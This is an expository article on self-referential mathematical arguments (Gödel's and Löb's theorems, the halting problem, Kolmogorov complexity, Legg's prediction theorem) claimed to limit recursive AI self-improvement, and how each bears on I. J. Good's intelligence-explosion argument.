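# Self-referential arguments for limits on intelligence, and how to assess them

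## The claim, and the mathematics it borrows

Self-referential arguments for limits on intelligence are arguments that an intelligent system cannot improve itself, or cannot keep improving itself, because of what happens when it reasons about itself, its own predictions or its successor (the system it becomes by rewriting itself, or a new one it builds). Most use a theorem from mathematical logic or the theory of computation, such as one of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, Löb's theorem or the unsolvability of the halting problem. They are directed against an argument that the British statistician I. J. Good published in 1965, and they bear on how far and how fast artificial intelligence could advance once AI systems design AI systems.

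### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is docile enough to tell people how to control it. Many later quotations drop this proviso, though Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) keeps it.

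The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), reconstructed the argument with each step explicit. Take a capacity that can be compared between systems, such as programming ability. Let G(x) be the amount of it that system x has, and G′(x) the highest amount that any system built by x could have. One premise is that people can build a system with more of the capacity than they have themselves. Another is that building ability keeps pace with the capacity, so that if G(a) is 10 per cent higher than G(b), G′(a) is at least 10 per cent higher than G′(b). Chalmers calls this second premise the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument.

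The explosion then follows by induction. Suppose people build a machine with δ times their own G, where δ is greater than 1. That machine can build one with at least δ times its own G, and so on, so the n-th machine reaches at least δⁿ times the human level. If δ = 1.1, G doubles within eight generations and rises a hundredfold within forty-nine. War, disinclination or deliberate prevention could still break the chain. Chalmers calls these "defeaters" and treats them separately because they stop a system from using an ability it has.

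Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how quickly this happens. Chalmers allowed decades for each step, while noting that others expect days. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky recast Good's paragraph as a problem about growth rates, asking how much more ability a system gains by using the ability it already has to improve itself.

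### Four conclusions that people run together

The general reply to Good is that some fact about self-reference stops or slows the chain of better designers. "Stops or slows" covers several possibilities, which Chalmers's notation helps to distinguish.

A critic may conclude that no designer can build one better than itself, so G′(x) never exceeds G(x). Or the critic may conclude that designers can build better designers, but only up to some ceiling of ability. A ceiling matters in practice only if one knows roughly where it is. Chalmers grants that physics and the principles of computation may impose one, but sees little reason to think that human cognition is anywhere near it.

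Another possible conclusion is that improvement slows, so that G′(x) always exceeds G(x), but by a shrinking margin. Whether this implies a ceiling depends on how fast the gains shrink, so an argument that returns diminish settles little until it gives the rate. Chalmers, who thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, gives the example of a 10 per cent gain followed by gains of 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on. Compounded for ever, those gains come to about 21 per cent, which is a ceiling. If the gains were instead 10, 5, 3.3 and 2.5 per cent (ten divided by the number of the generation), the total would have no bound, although the first doubling would take some 620 generations, compared with eight at a constant 10 per cent.

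Finally, a successor may be better even though its designer cannot prove it. This does not affect G′. The lack of proof would stop a designer that refuses to act without one, and it would worry anyone who wants assurance about what the successor will do, but a designer content with testing could continue.

The four kinds of limit are easy to confuse. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, a 2015 survey by the computer scientist Yampolskiy, lists them together as arguments against the possibility of recursively self-improving software. It includes physical limits on computation (a ceiling), a proof that the information in successive versions grows only logarithmically (a slower rate), Löb's theorem (no guarantee) and an attempted proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible (no self-improvement at all). Only the last would rule out such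 software, and only if the proof succeeded.

An older argument from Gödel's theorem is separate from these. J. R. Lucas argued in 1961, and Roger Penrose later, that the theorem shows human minds are more than computing machines. If they were right, the obstacle would be building a machine with human ability, before Good's chain began. Chalmers rejects the argument and adds that it would not block the explosion anyway, because nothing in Good's reasoning requires the machine to be a classical computer.

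### The diagonal argument and the halting problem

A diagonal argument is a proof that builds, from any given procedure, a case on which that procedure fails. For example, suppose we have a list of functions g₀, g₁, g₂ and so on. We can define a new function whose value at x is gₓ(x) + 1. If the list begins with g₀(x) = 0, g₁(x) = x and g₂(x) = x², the new function takes the values 1, 2 and 5 at the inputs 0, 1 and 2. It differs from each gₙ at the input n, so it is not on the list.

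The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* applies this construction to the primitive recursive functions, roughly those a program can compute if the number of repetitions in each loop is set before the loop starts. The new function is not primitive recursive, but a slightly more general kind of program can compute it by finding the x-th definition on the list, working out its value at x, and adding one.

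Alan Turing's proof about halting, from the 1930s, applies the construction to programs in general. Suppose that a program H takes the text of any program p and any input x, and always outputs correctly whether p eventually stops when run on x. One can then write a program D that takes the text of a program p, uses H to check whether p stops when given its own text as input, and does the opposite. D loops for ever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs for ever". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H outputs, so H is wrong about D. This contradicts the assumption that H is always correct, so H cannot exist.

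The proof requires H to be a total computable procedure, meaning a program that always halts with an answer. H must also be right about every program, and those programs may use unlimited time and memory. Relaxing any of these conditions removes the contradiction. A program that runs p and reports "stops" if p stops never gives a wrong answer, but it gives no answer on D. Running p for a million steps is enough to learn whether it stops within that time. A machine with n bits of memory and no outside input has only 2ⁿ possible states, so it either stops within 2ⁿ steps or returns to an earlier state and loops. Turing's theorem is also a worst-case result. It shows that a failing case exists, but gives no estimate of how common such cases are among programs people want to run.

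### Kleene's recursion theorem

D received its own text as input. In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved that a program can obtain its own text without being given it. For any program Q with two inputs, there is a program p that, on every input y, behaves exactly as Q does when given p's text and y. In effect, a programmer can include the line "let p be the text of this program" in any program.

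A sentence of English can do something similar:

> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the instruction itself. The general construction uses the s-m-n theorem. Given the text i of a two-input program and a value a for its first input, one can mechanically compute the text s(i, a) of a one-input program with a built in. Let R be the program that, on inputs x and y, computes s(x, x) and then runs Q on s(x, x) and y. Let r be the text of R, and let p = s(r, r). On input y, p does what R does on r and y, which is to run Q on s(r, r) and y. Since s(r, r) is p, p runs Q on its own text and y.

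Such a program is a fixed point, which here means a program or sentence that refers to its own description. The theorem requires only a general-purpose programming language. It guarantees that a program can obtain its own text, but not that it can predict its own behaviour. For example, a program can be written to obtain its own text, simulate itself to find out what number it will print, and then print that number plus one. It never prints anything, because each simulation starts another without end.

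### Gödel's incompleteness theorems

Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorems concern formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. The theorems apply to any system F that meets three conditions. F must be consistent, meaning it never proves both a statement and its negation. Its set of axioms must be decidable, meaning a program can tell whether any given sentence is an axiom and can therefore check any supposed proof. F must also contain enough arithmetic. A few basic laws of addition and multiplication suffice for the first theorem, while the standard proofs of the second need a little more, including some form of induction.

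By the first theorem, there is then a statement in F's language that F can neither prove nor refute. Gödel coded formulas and proofs as numbers, so that arithmetic could express statements about provability in F. He then constructed a sentence G for which F proves "G if and only if G is not provable in F". Suppose F proved G. F can check any finite proof, so it would also prove that G is provable, and hence, by the equivalence, the negation of G. F would therefore be inconsistent. Gödel needed an assumption somewhat stronger than consistency to show that F cannot refute G either. J. Barkley Rosser removed the need for that assumption in 1936 by using a more elaborate sentence.

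Unprovability is always relative to a system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* warns that many readers instead take the theorems to show that some truths are beyond all proof. In 1944, for example, Reuben Goodstein proved that certain sequences of whole numbers always reach zero, using methods stronger than Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the whole numbers. In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. Some useful systems have no such gaps. Alfred Tarski showed that elementary Euclidean geometry can prove or disprove every statement in its language.

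The second theorem is that F cannot prove its own consistency. Here too, a different system may be able to. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that Peano arithmetic is consistent, using a principle of induction that goes beyond Peano arithmetic. Consistency is weaker than soundness, the property that everything a system proves is true. For example, adding the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic produces a system that is unsound but, by the second theorem, consistent.

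An AI system may not meet Gödel's conditions. The note *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI* (2026) points out that a large language model is not a set of axioms with rules of inference, and that "consistency" has no clear formal meaning for it. The theorems apply directly to a machine only to the extent that it works as a theorem prover.

### Löb's theorem

Ideally, a sound system would prove, for every statement P, "if this system proves P, then P". Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955, shows that a consistent system can prove this conditional only if it also proves P. Peano arithmetic proves the conditional for 2 + 2 = 4, where it adds nothing, but not for Goodstein's theorem, which Peano arithmetic can't prove, even though the conditional is true. If P is 0 = 1, the conditional is equivalent to the system's own consistency. A consistent system can't prove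 0 = 1, so it can't prove its own consistency either, which is Gödel's second theorem.

Löb's theorem requires Gödel's conditions and three more on how the system represents its own proofs, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* sets out. If the system proves P, it proves that P is provable. It proves that if "P implies Q" and P are provable, so is Q. And it proves that if P is provable, then it is provable that P is provable. Ordinary formal arithmetic satisfies all three. The theorem matters for self-improvement because a designer that reasons by formal proof may want conditionals of the form "if P is provable, then P" about a successor that uses the same system.

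### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program prints it. The first million digits of π also have low complexity, because a short program can compute them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. For any n, at least one string of n bits has no program shorter than itself, because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 programs shorter than n bits.

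The definition assumes a fixed programming language, though changing the language shifts every value by at most a constant. It also ignores running time, which matters more for arguments about intelligence. A program that plays perfect chess by searching every possible continuation fits on a few pages, so perfect chess has low Kolmogorov complexity even though no computer could finish the search.

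### The views and their holders

- A program can build nothing greater than itself. Yampolskiy reports a version in terms of Kolmogorov complexity and offers a proof by contradiction of his own.
- Every predictor has a blind spot. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved a theorem to this effect in 2006 with a diagonal argument.
- A mind cannot fully model itself. Yampolskiy argues that a complete self-model would take up all of a system's memory and lead to an infinite regress.
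- A system cannot prove its successor trustworthy. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff drew this difficulty from Löb's theorem in 2013 and named it the Löbian obstacle.
- A designer must outrank any successor it fully understands. The logician Samuel Allen Alexander defends this for idealised machines that know only truths.
- No automatic test can recognise every improvement. Yampolskiy takes this from Rice's theorem, a generalisation of Turing's result on halting.
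- Self-reference leaves improvement open. Chalmers's defence of the proportionality thesis points this way, as does Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite will help.

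## The view that a program can build nothing greater than itself

John von Neumann, who worked out the first mathematical theory of self-reproducing machines in the 1940s, thought that only small machines are unable to build anything greater than themselves. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he wrote that below a critical size the process of machines building machines degenerates, while above it each machine can build others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself". He never defined complexity exactly. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), he roughly meant an object's ability to do difficult and intricate things.

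To prove that no program can build one greater than itself, people define "greater" by a property that a program cannot increase by its own computation, such as the set of problems it can ever solve, the length of its shortest description, or its level in a hierarchy of computability. They then treat that property as intelligence, or as something intelligence requires. They are right, or nearly right, that computation cannot increase these properties, but wrong to equate them with intelligence.

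### "It would already be that smart"

In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) asked subscribers of SL4, a mailing list about superhuman intelligence, for a working model of recursive self-improvement (RSI), and listed arguments for and against RSI being possible. One argument against was that an agent able to reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent "would already be that smart".

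Yampolskiy later presented the idea as a proof by contradiction. The argument starts with a program R that cannot solve some problem X, and supposes that R can solve X after rewriting its own code. Because R did the rewriting, the rewriting counts as part of R's way of solving X. R could therefore solve X from the start, which contradicts the assumption that it couldn't. Yampolskiy concludes that no change R makes to its own code can enable it to solve X.

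The proof uses "cannot solve" in two senses. Suppose a program multiplies numbers by repeated addition. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers may take it nearly 10²⁰ additions, or about 3,000 years at a billion additions a second. The program then discovers the method taught in school, which needs about 400 single-digit multiplications, and revises its own code to use it. It now finishes in well under a second. The original program cannot multiply 20-digit numbers in a second if we count only the code it started with, but it eventually can if we count everything it goes on to do, including the revision.

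If "cannot solve X" means "cannot solve X now", the assumption describes R before the rewrite, and R can solve X afterwards without contradicting it. If it means "cannot ever solve X, by any route", R will never solve X by modifying itself, but only because the assumption rules that out. Yampolskiy needs the weaker sense for the proof to apply to real programs, all of which fail at something today, and the stronger sense to reach a contradiction.

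In this argument, to use Chalmers's notation, G(x) includes whatever x's successors can do, so G′(x) cannot exceed G(x). This way of counting is allowed, but it would make the first machine able to start Good's chain superintelligent from the day someone switched it on. Its successors would add nothing to its score, even though the explosion would still happen. Yudkowsky, in *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008), compares this reasoning to inferring that Einstein's mother must have been a great physicist.

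Mahoney's wording also covers an agent that can only test a better one. Testing often takes less ability than performing. For example, a weak chess player can set two programs to play each other and see which wins.

Yampolskiy also suggests that a system might be unable to produce more intelligence for the same reason that nobody can build a perpetual-motion machine. Such a machine would violate the conservation of energy, a law with an exact definition of energy and a long experimental record. Nobody has stated a comparable law for intelligence. The closest mathematical result concerns Kolmogorov complexity.

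### How complexity grows along a chain of successors

Another argument on Mahoney's list was that no Turing machine (an idealised computer) can output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity (also called Kolmogorov complexity). Taken literally, this is false, as Peter de Blanc pointed out on the list a week later. A machine could build a copy of itself that differs only in having a model number one higher. The copy could do the same, and so on, producing an infinite chain of different machines. Let K be the complexity of the first machine. Only finitely many machines have a complexity of K or less, because there are only finitely many programs that short, so the chain must eventually reach a machine with a complexity above K. The builder of the earliest such machine has a complexity of K or less, so it has built something more complex than itself.

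McCabe (2008) agreed with de Blanc in a reply and gave the correct theorem. The complexity of a program's output is at most the complexity of the program plus that of its input, plus a small constant. A program can therefore produce output more complex than itself, but only slightly.

Later that year Mahoney proposed a formal model that gives a limit for the whole chain. As Yampolskiy describes it, a goal is a function that scores every output. One program improves on another if, roughly, it scores higher in the same running time. A program is recursively self-improving if it prints the text of a program that improves on it, which prints the text of a better one, and so on for ever.

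Call the programs P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. Anyone who has P₁ can recover Pₙ mechanically, by running P₁ to get P₂, running P₂ to get P₃, and stopping after n − 1 steps. The instructions for doing this consist of the text of P₁, a loop of fixed length, and the number n. Writing n in binary takes about log₂ n bits. Therefore

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + log₂ n + c,

where K now stands for Kolmogorov complexity and c is a constant that covers the loop. (Strictly, there is also a smaller term for marking where the number ends.) For n = 1,000,000, log₂ n is just under 20. Apart from the constant, then, a million generations of self-improvement add at most about 20 bits, which is less than three letters of ordinary text. McCabe's theorem alone, applied generation by generation, would allow a fixed number of extra bits each time. The chain's limit is far lower because the instructions need the loop only once.

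Yampolskiy concludes from the result that a self-improving program could gain very little knowledge in practice, even if such programs are possible in theory.

However, the bound does not limit the score. Suppose the goal rewards large numbers, and let Pₙ be a program that prints n times t when it has t steps to run. By Kleene's recursion theorem, Pₙ can obtain its own text and print it with n + 1 in place of n. This chain fits Mahoney's definition. Its millionth program scores a million times as much as the first but contains only about 20 more bits. None of these programs is intelligent, but they show that the score can grow without limit while the complexity barely increases. McCabe made a similar point about hardware. A billion PCs can do far more work than one PC, but they are probably not vastly more complex, since describing identical machines takes only a description of one and about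 30 bits for the number.

In a September 2008 exchange with Denis (2008), another subscriber, Mahoney agreed that the model's definitions do not distinguish a program that rewrites itself from any program whose output would score higher if the program ran longer. Mahoney therefore proposed reserving the term RSI for systems that use no information beyond what they had at the start. This would exclude evolution, human education and machine learning, as Mahoney said it should. The logarithmic bound needs the same restriction, because its derivation recovers Pₙ from P₁ and n alone. The derivation fails if the programs read, experiment or train on new data along the way.

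### Whether a better predictor must be more complex

In 2023 the Twitter user atroyn argued that Kolmogorov complexity rules out self-improvement for any intelligent program. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a blog post in reply, quotes most of the argument. atroyn defines intelligence as the ability to make correct predictions about the world from the information available, and argues that a program must express more of the world's complexity to predict more of it. So if p₂ is more intelligent than p₁, it must be more complex. But p₁ cannot print a program more complex than itself, so it cannot build p₂.

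The last step is sound, up to a constant. The mistake is to assume that a better predictor must be more complex. The Kolmogorov complexity of p₁ reflects everything p₁ does, including its errors, and a program whose errors follow no pattern can be very complex. The post contrasts such programs with an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which initially gives simple hypotheses more weight and updates the weights correctly after every observation. A fairly short program can specify a workable approximation to this reasoner and would predict better than a long program full of idiosyncratic errors.

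A commenter on the post gives a plainer example. One program stores a hundred measured positions of a ball thrown on the Moon and draws straight lines between them. Another computes the parabola from the ball's starting position, velocity and the Moon's gravity. The second program is simpler and more accurate.

Other commenters read the argument more charitably. Suppose p₁ is already the shortest program that reaches its level of accuracy. Any more accurate program also reaches that level, so it cannot be shorter than p₁. This reasoning is correct, but it applies only to programs that nobody could shorten without losing accuracy. An AI that people write is very unlikely to be one of them, and its successors need not be either. Even a program of the minimum length might work by improving itself before it answers. Complexity is sometimes necessary, as Legg's theorem shows for predictors that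 must learn every sequence up to a high complexity, but it is never enough.

*Complexity and Intelligence* gives an extreme example of the gap between complexity and ability. A program of a few hundred bits might state the laws of a universe and, with unlimited memory and time, simulate all of it, including any civilisations that arose there. The simulated universe would be no more complex than the program. The human who wrote the program would be far more complex, because it takes an enormous number of bits to single out one brain from all possible brains. For the same reason, so would any single vast mind within the simulated civilisation. Yudkowsky asks which would be more powerful, that one "complex" mind or the "simple" civilisation it belonged to. Complexity is also easy to increase without any benefit, since a few million random changes will make a program much more complex and probably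 break it.

Yudkowsky does accept a limit on sealed systems. A variant of Turing's argument shows that if a program correctly decides halting for every program up to some size, that size can exceed the solver's own complexity by at most a constant. A sealed system therefore cannot keep increasing that size for ever. Yudkowsky expects real programs to fall far short of this limit. He would be astounded by a Turing machine with 500 states (roughly, 500 instructions) that settled halting for every machine with up to 50. His example of something beyond a sealed mind is the Busy Beaver number for 100 states, the longest that a machine of that size can run before halting, and he doubts that even a civilisation growing without end would ever determine it. The limit on sealed systems is still far above anything that Good's argument requires.

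### What computation can add

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, but people usually want a better program because it gives better answers in the time they have. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made this point about atroyn's argument using AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero has almost the same Kolmogorov complexity after one game of self-play as after 10²⁰ games, since the source code differs only in the few characters that set the number of games. But the version that has played 10²⁰ games is far more useful to anyone who wants to play Go now.

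*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem from Claude Shannon's information theory, to raise a related worry about language models that generate their own training data. Let Y be data about some part of the world X, and let Z be anything computed from Y without looking at X again. Then Z contains no more information about X than Y does (I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)). The mathematician Leonid Levin proved a similar limit for algorithmic information. The paper argues that a self-improving system must construct and test explicit models, such as programs, equations or causal models. It does not rule out self-improvement, and it accepts that a neural network that really did this would qualify. A language model that writes a program, runs it and keeps it only if it passes a test seems to meet at least part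 of this requirement.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, ask why these conservation results fit machine learning in practice so badly. AlphaZero learned Go without any human games. A short text can state the rules and the learning algorithm, yet training produced a large network that plays better than any person. Both Shannon's theory and Kolmogorov's appear to imply that the network learned next to nothing. Finzi and colleagues trace the conflict to both theories' assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer would gain nothing from training because it could work out the best move in every position from the rules alone, whereas an observer with limited time has a great deal to gain.

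Their alternative measure, epiplexity, depends on how much computation the observer can do. The shortest description of some data that an observer can use with a fixed amount of computation consists of a model of the patterns in the data and a record of whatever the model doesn't predict. Epiplexity is the amount of information in the model. Random noise has almost none because it contains no patterns, and a single character repeated a million times has very little because a trivial model describes it.

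Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to a simple rule, has more epiplexity. An observer with unlimited computing power could run the rule and predict everything. A limited observer does better to learn which shapes emerge, such as the gliders that travel across the grid, and how they interact. The resulting model can contain more structure than the rule that generated the data. Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity in practice by tracking a network's prediction error during training and taking the area between the error curve and its final level.

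By this measure, computation alone can create information, and a program that works on its own output can end up with more usable structure than it started with. This undercuts the idea that a system with limited time can never get more out of a computation than it put in. However, Finzi and colleagues add that high epiplexity does not guarantee good results on any particular task, so their work gives no estimate of how far a self-improving system could go.

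### What a program has to observe

One part of the complexity argument still holds. If somebody tosses a coin and hides it, a program cannot deduce how it landed, and it cannot design a successor that could deduce it. Byrnes considers this the true core of atroyn's argument. A system would also need observation to learn the contents of a sealed letter, or the result of an experiment that nobody has run, if theory leaves the result open.

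How much this matters depends on what a system could still do with the information it can already reach. Byrnes points out that an AI could draw many more conclusions from what it already knows, since learning the axioms of mathematics doesn't mean knowing all the theorems. It could also study data it has not yet examined, carry out plans it has not yet tried, rewrite its code to run faster, or run as a million cooperating copies. An AI could improve a great deal in these ways before it needed a fact that nobody had recorded.

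In principle, a program may not need observation to learn mathematics. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a sealed system with unlimited memory that writes out every experience it could have within some number of steps, and its own reaction to each. Seeing a proof written in the sky would teach this system no mathematics it could not have worked out without looking. Seeing the actual stars would still tell it where in the universe it was.

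A real system also need not be sealed off from outside information. Mahoney estimated that the human genome supplies about 10⁷ bits of design for a brain that goes on to learn about 10⁹ bits, a hundred times as much. He listed these figures among the arguments in favour of self-improvement, because a design of 10⁷ bits is small enough for people to understand. Observation takes time, however, and a cleverer chemist cannot make a slow reaction finish sooner just by thinking about it. This could slow Good's chain wherever better designs depend on slow experiments. Software is less affected, because a computer can test a program by running it.

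### Levels of computability

Some critics measure intelligence by the kinds of problem a machine can solve in principle. No ordinary program can decide for every program whether it halts. Logicians also study imaginary machines with an oracle, a device that supplies the answers to some problem, even one that no program can solve. A machine with an oracle for halting could decide whether any ordinary program halts. But Turing's argument also applies to machines with this oracle, so deciding which of them halt would take a stronger oracle, and so on without end.

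Lucas and Penrose argued that whatever machine someone offers as a model of the mind, the mind can do something the machine cannot. Given any consistent formal system F that contains enough arithmetic, they said, a person can see that F's Gödel sentence is true, while F cannot prove it.

Turing had already answered this argument in 1950. He granted that every particular machine has limits, but replied that nobody had proved that the human intellect has none, and that a person who finds a question one machine gets wrong has not outdone all machines at once. The argument also requires the person to know that F is consistent. F itself can prove "if F is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true", so without that knowledge the person has no advantage over F. Nobody has that knowledge about a system as complicated as a human mind. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that the argument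 shows at most that if people are machines, they cannot know which machines they are. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, notes that no argument that thought is non-computable has become as generally accepted as Turing's proof about halting.

Rapaport wrote that text as one side of a proposed debate with Selmer Bringsjord, who has used the levels of computability to argue against an intelligence explosion. Bringsjord argues that a system at the level of Turing machines can never create one above that level, so a chain of systems that begins with ordinary AI can never reach intelligence far beyond that of humans. He adds that people are already above the Turing level, in which case AI cannot even match them.

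In a reply to commentators on the 2010 paper, Chalmers objects that intelligence in the ordinary sense does not depend on a system's level. If people, including Einstein, are at the Turing level, so are mice and apes. Intelligence can evidently vary greatly within that level, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that any human is near the top of it. Chalmers also questions whether the levels are a barrier. The theorem covers only what a machine can create from its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no program can simulate, an AI might use them to assemble a machine above its own level. If the human brain relies on such processes, engineers could presumably use them too.

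Jiří Wiedermann, a computer scientist, reaches a similar conclusion to Bringsjord's by another route. In Yampolskiy's summary, Wiedermann arranges cognitive systems in an infinite hierarchy and sets the upper bound of human-level intelligence at Σ₂, the second level of the arithmetical hierarchy. The first level contains questions that a search can settle when the answer is yes, such as whether a program halts. A Σ₂ question asks whether there is some number for which a checkable condition holds in all of infinitely many cases, such as whether there is an input size beyond which a given program never halts. Wiedermann holds that machines above the Turing level are possible in theory but that nobody can build them, because they would need information that no computation can supply. Yet he also expects future machines to solve the problems that people can solve, only much faster and more reliably.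 Most people would call a machine that did a century of human research in a year superintelligent, whatever its place in the hierarchy.

Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, proves that self-revision leaves an agent at the same level of computability. Lu treats everything about the agent that can change as data, including its problem-solving code, memory, training procedure, tests and the part that designs improvements. Suppose the agent has access to a fixed resource A, such as a database or an oracle, and that a program with access to A could carry out each of its revisions. Then a single unchanging program with access to A can simulate the agent step by step, through any number of rewrites. If the agent always arrives at the correct answer to some yes-or-no problem, so does the simulator, so a program with access to A could have solved the problem from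 the start. The agent can therefore never decide halting for all programs that use A, however often it redesigns its own method of redesign.

Lu states that this does not limit practical improvement. The level includes every yes-or-no problem that some program with access to A can decide in any finite amount of time and memory, so it does not distinguish fast programs from slow ones. In one of Lu's examples, an agent builds an ever longer table of answers to a computable problem and looks answers up instead of working them out. The number of questions it can answer quickly grows without limit, but its level stays the same. Training a language model on a finite dataset cannot raise its level either, because a program could include the whole dataset in its text.

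Lu also ran an experiment on improvement within a level. Programs had to learn an unknown yes-or-no rule with 12 adjustable coefficients by asking a teacher 12 questions, and some could revise how they chose their questions. Lu measured the share of inputs for which each program could already guarantee the right answer, averaged over the course of learning. After Lu changed which inputs were common, a program that kept revising its procedure averaged about 50 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for one that kept its old procedure. A standard method that always picked the most useful next question from a sample averaged 53 per cent and needed less computation. All these programs are at the same level of computability, so the level could not have predicted these differences.

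## The view that every predictor has a blind spot

Choosing well usually requires predicting well. A chess player has to predict replies, and an engineer has to predict how a bridge will bear a load. If every predictor must fail somewhere, it seems every intelligence must as well.

It is true that for any program that makes predictions, there is a sequence of events on which it is always wrong. But the sequence differs from one predictor to the next, and a better predictor can learn it, so the theorem does not set an upper limit on predictive ability. The difficult case is a rival of equal ability that tries to make the prediction fail.

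### The opposite sequence

Suppose a program p reads a string of 0s and 1s and always halts with a guess at the next bit. A second program, q, runs p, outputs the opposite of its guess, adds that bit to the string and repeats. q outputs a computable sequence, and p gets every bit of it wrong. Since q is p with a few extra instructions, the sequence is barely more complex than p.

For example, suppose predictor A guesses 0 first and then repeats the previous bit. Its bad sequence starts with 1. A then guesses 1, so the next bit is 0, and the sequence continues 1010... Suppose predictor B guesses 1 first and then guesses the opposite of the previous bit. B predicts every bit of 1010... correctly. Its bad sequence is 0000..., which A predicts perfectly.

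Predictor C follows whichever of A and B has made fewer mistakes so far, and follows A when they are tied. C makes at most one mistake on either of those sequences. C's own bad sequence is 11001100..., which another simple predictor could learn by guessing the opposite of the bit two places back.

### Putnam and Dawid

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published this kind of argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to define how strongly any evidence supports any prediction. Putnam treated such a definition as the design for a learning machine. The machine should eventually learn every computable pattern, and a program should be able to compute its forecasts. In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no machine can meet both requirements. Let each bit be 0 if the machine gives 1 a probability above one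 half, and 1 otherwise. This pattern is computable, but the machine never gives the correct next bit more than an even chance. Putnam concluded that there can be no "cleverest possible" learning machine.

Putnam thought that scientists avoid this problem because they can adopt any proposed hypothesis that fits the data. They will find any computable pattern this way, provided someone proposes it. Sterkenburg replies that the difficulty lies in where the proposals come from. If a program generates them, then the program and the method together have a blind spot of their own. If they come from somewhere else, Carnap's machine could use them too. The argument therefore doesn't show that people have an advantage over machines.

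In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that does learn every computable pattern. It takes a weighted average of all computable hypotheses and shifts the weight towards those that predict well. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that the predictor avoids Putnam's argument only because no program can compute it.

Statisticians reached a similar result through weather forecasting. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 70 per cent of the days given a 70 per cent chance of rain. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) proved that no forecasting rule is calibrated for every possible run of weather. In a comment on that paper, A. P. Dawid gave a simpler example, in which it rains exactly when the forecast chance of rain is below one half. No forecasting rule can be calibrated for this weather, because it always rains after a forecast below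 one half and never rains otherwise. Dawid concluded that there is no universal algorithm for induction.

### Legg's theorem

These results leave open whether a simple predictor could learn every sequence of moderate complexity. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that it could not, even with unlimited time, memory and data. Legg counts a sequence as learned if the predictor makes only finitely many mistakes on it. The theorem is that if p can learn every computable sequence of Kolmogorov complexity up to n, then

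K(p) > n − c,

where c is a constant that does not depend on p or n.

To prove it, let ω be the sequence in which every bit is the opposite of p's guess. The shortest program that makes the same guesses as p can generate ω if we add instructions for reversing each guess, so the complexity of ω, K(ω), is at most K(p) + c. Since p is wrong about every bit of ω, it never learns ω. But p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, so K(ω) must be greater than n. Therefore n < K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c.

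A predictor of roughly n bits is also enough. It contains the number h of programs up to n bits long that never stop producing output. After seeing k bits, the predictor runs all programs up to n bits long in parallel until h of them have each produced k + 1 bits. Of those h, it finds the first, in a fixed order, whose output matches the data so far, and predicts that program's next bit. Once k is large enough, only programs that never stop producing output get that far, and the data have ruled out all those whose output differs from the sequence. Writing down h takes about n bits. No short program could calculate h from n, because the whole predictor would then be short, which would contradict the theorem.

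The theorem concerns predictors that must learn every sequence up to a given complexity. A single very complex sequence can still be easy to learn. For example, if a sequence has a million random bits followed by endless zeros, a predictor that always guesses 0 will make about half a million mistakes and then predict every bit correctly.

### Predictors that mathematics cannot identify

Legg also proved that, for large enough n, a sound formal system cannot prove of any particular program that it learns every sequence of complexity up to n. If a system could, one could write a program that searches the system's proofs until it finds one of this kind, then prints the predictor the proof is about. The search program contains only the rules of the system, a loop and the number n, so its length is about log₂ n bits plus a constant. The predictor it prints can't be much more complex than that.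 But by the first theorem, the predictor's complexity is at least n − c, which is far greater than log₂ n when n is large.

Legg estimates that reasonable formal systems reach the limit when n is around 1,000, the number of bits in about 125 characters of plain text. He concludes that mathematics cannot be used to discover extremely powerful predictors, and that developing very general ones must become mainly experimental.

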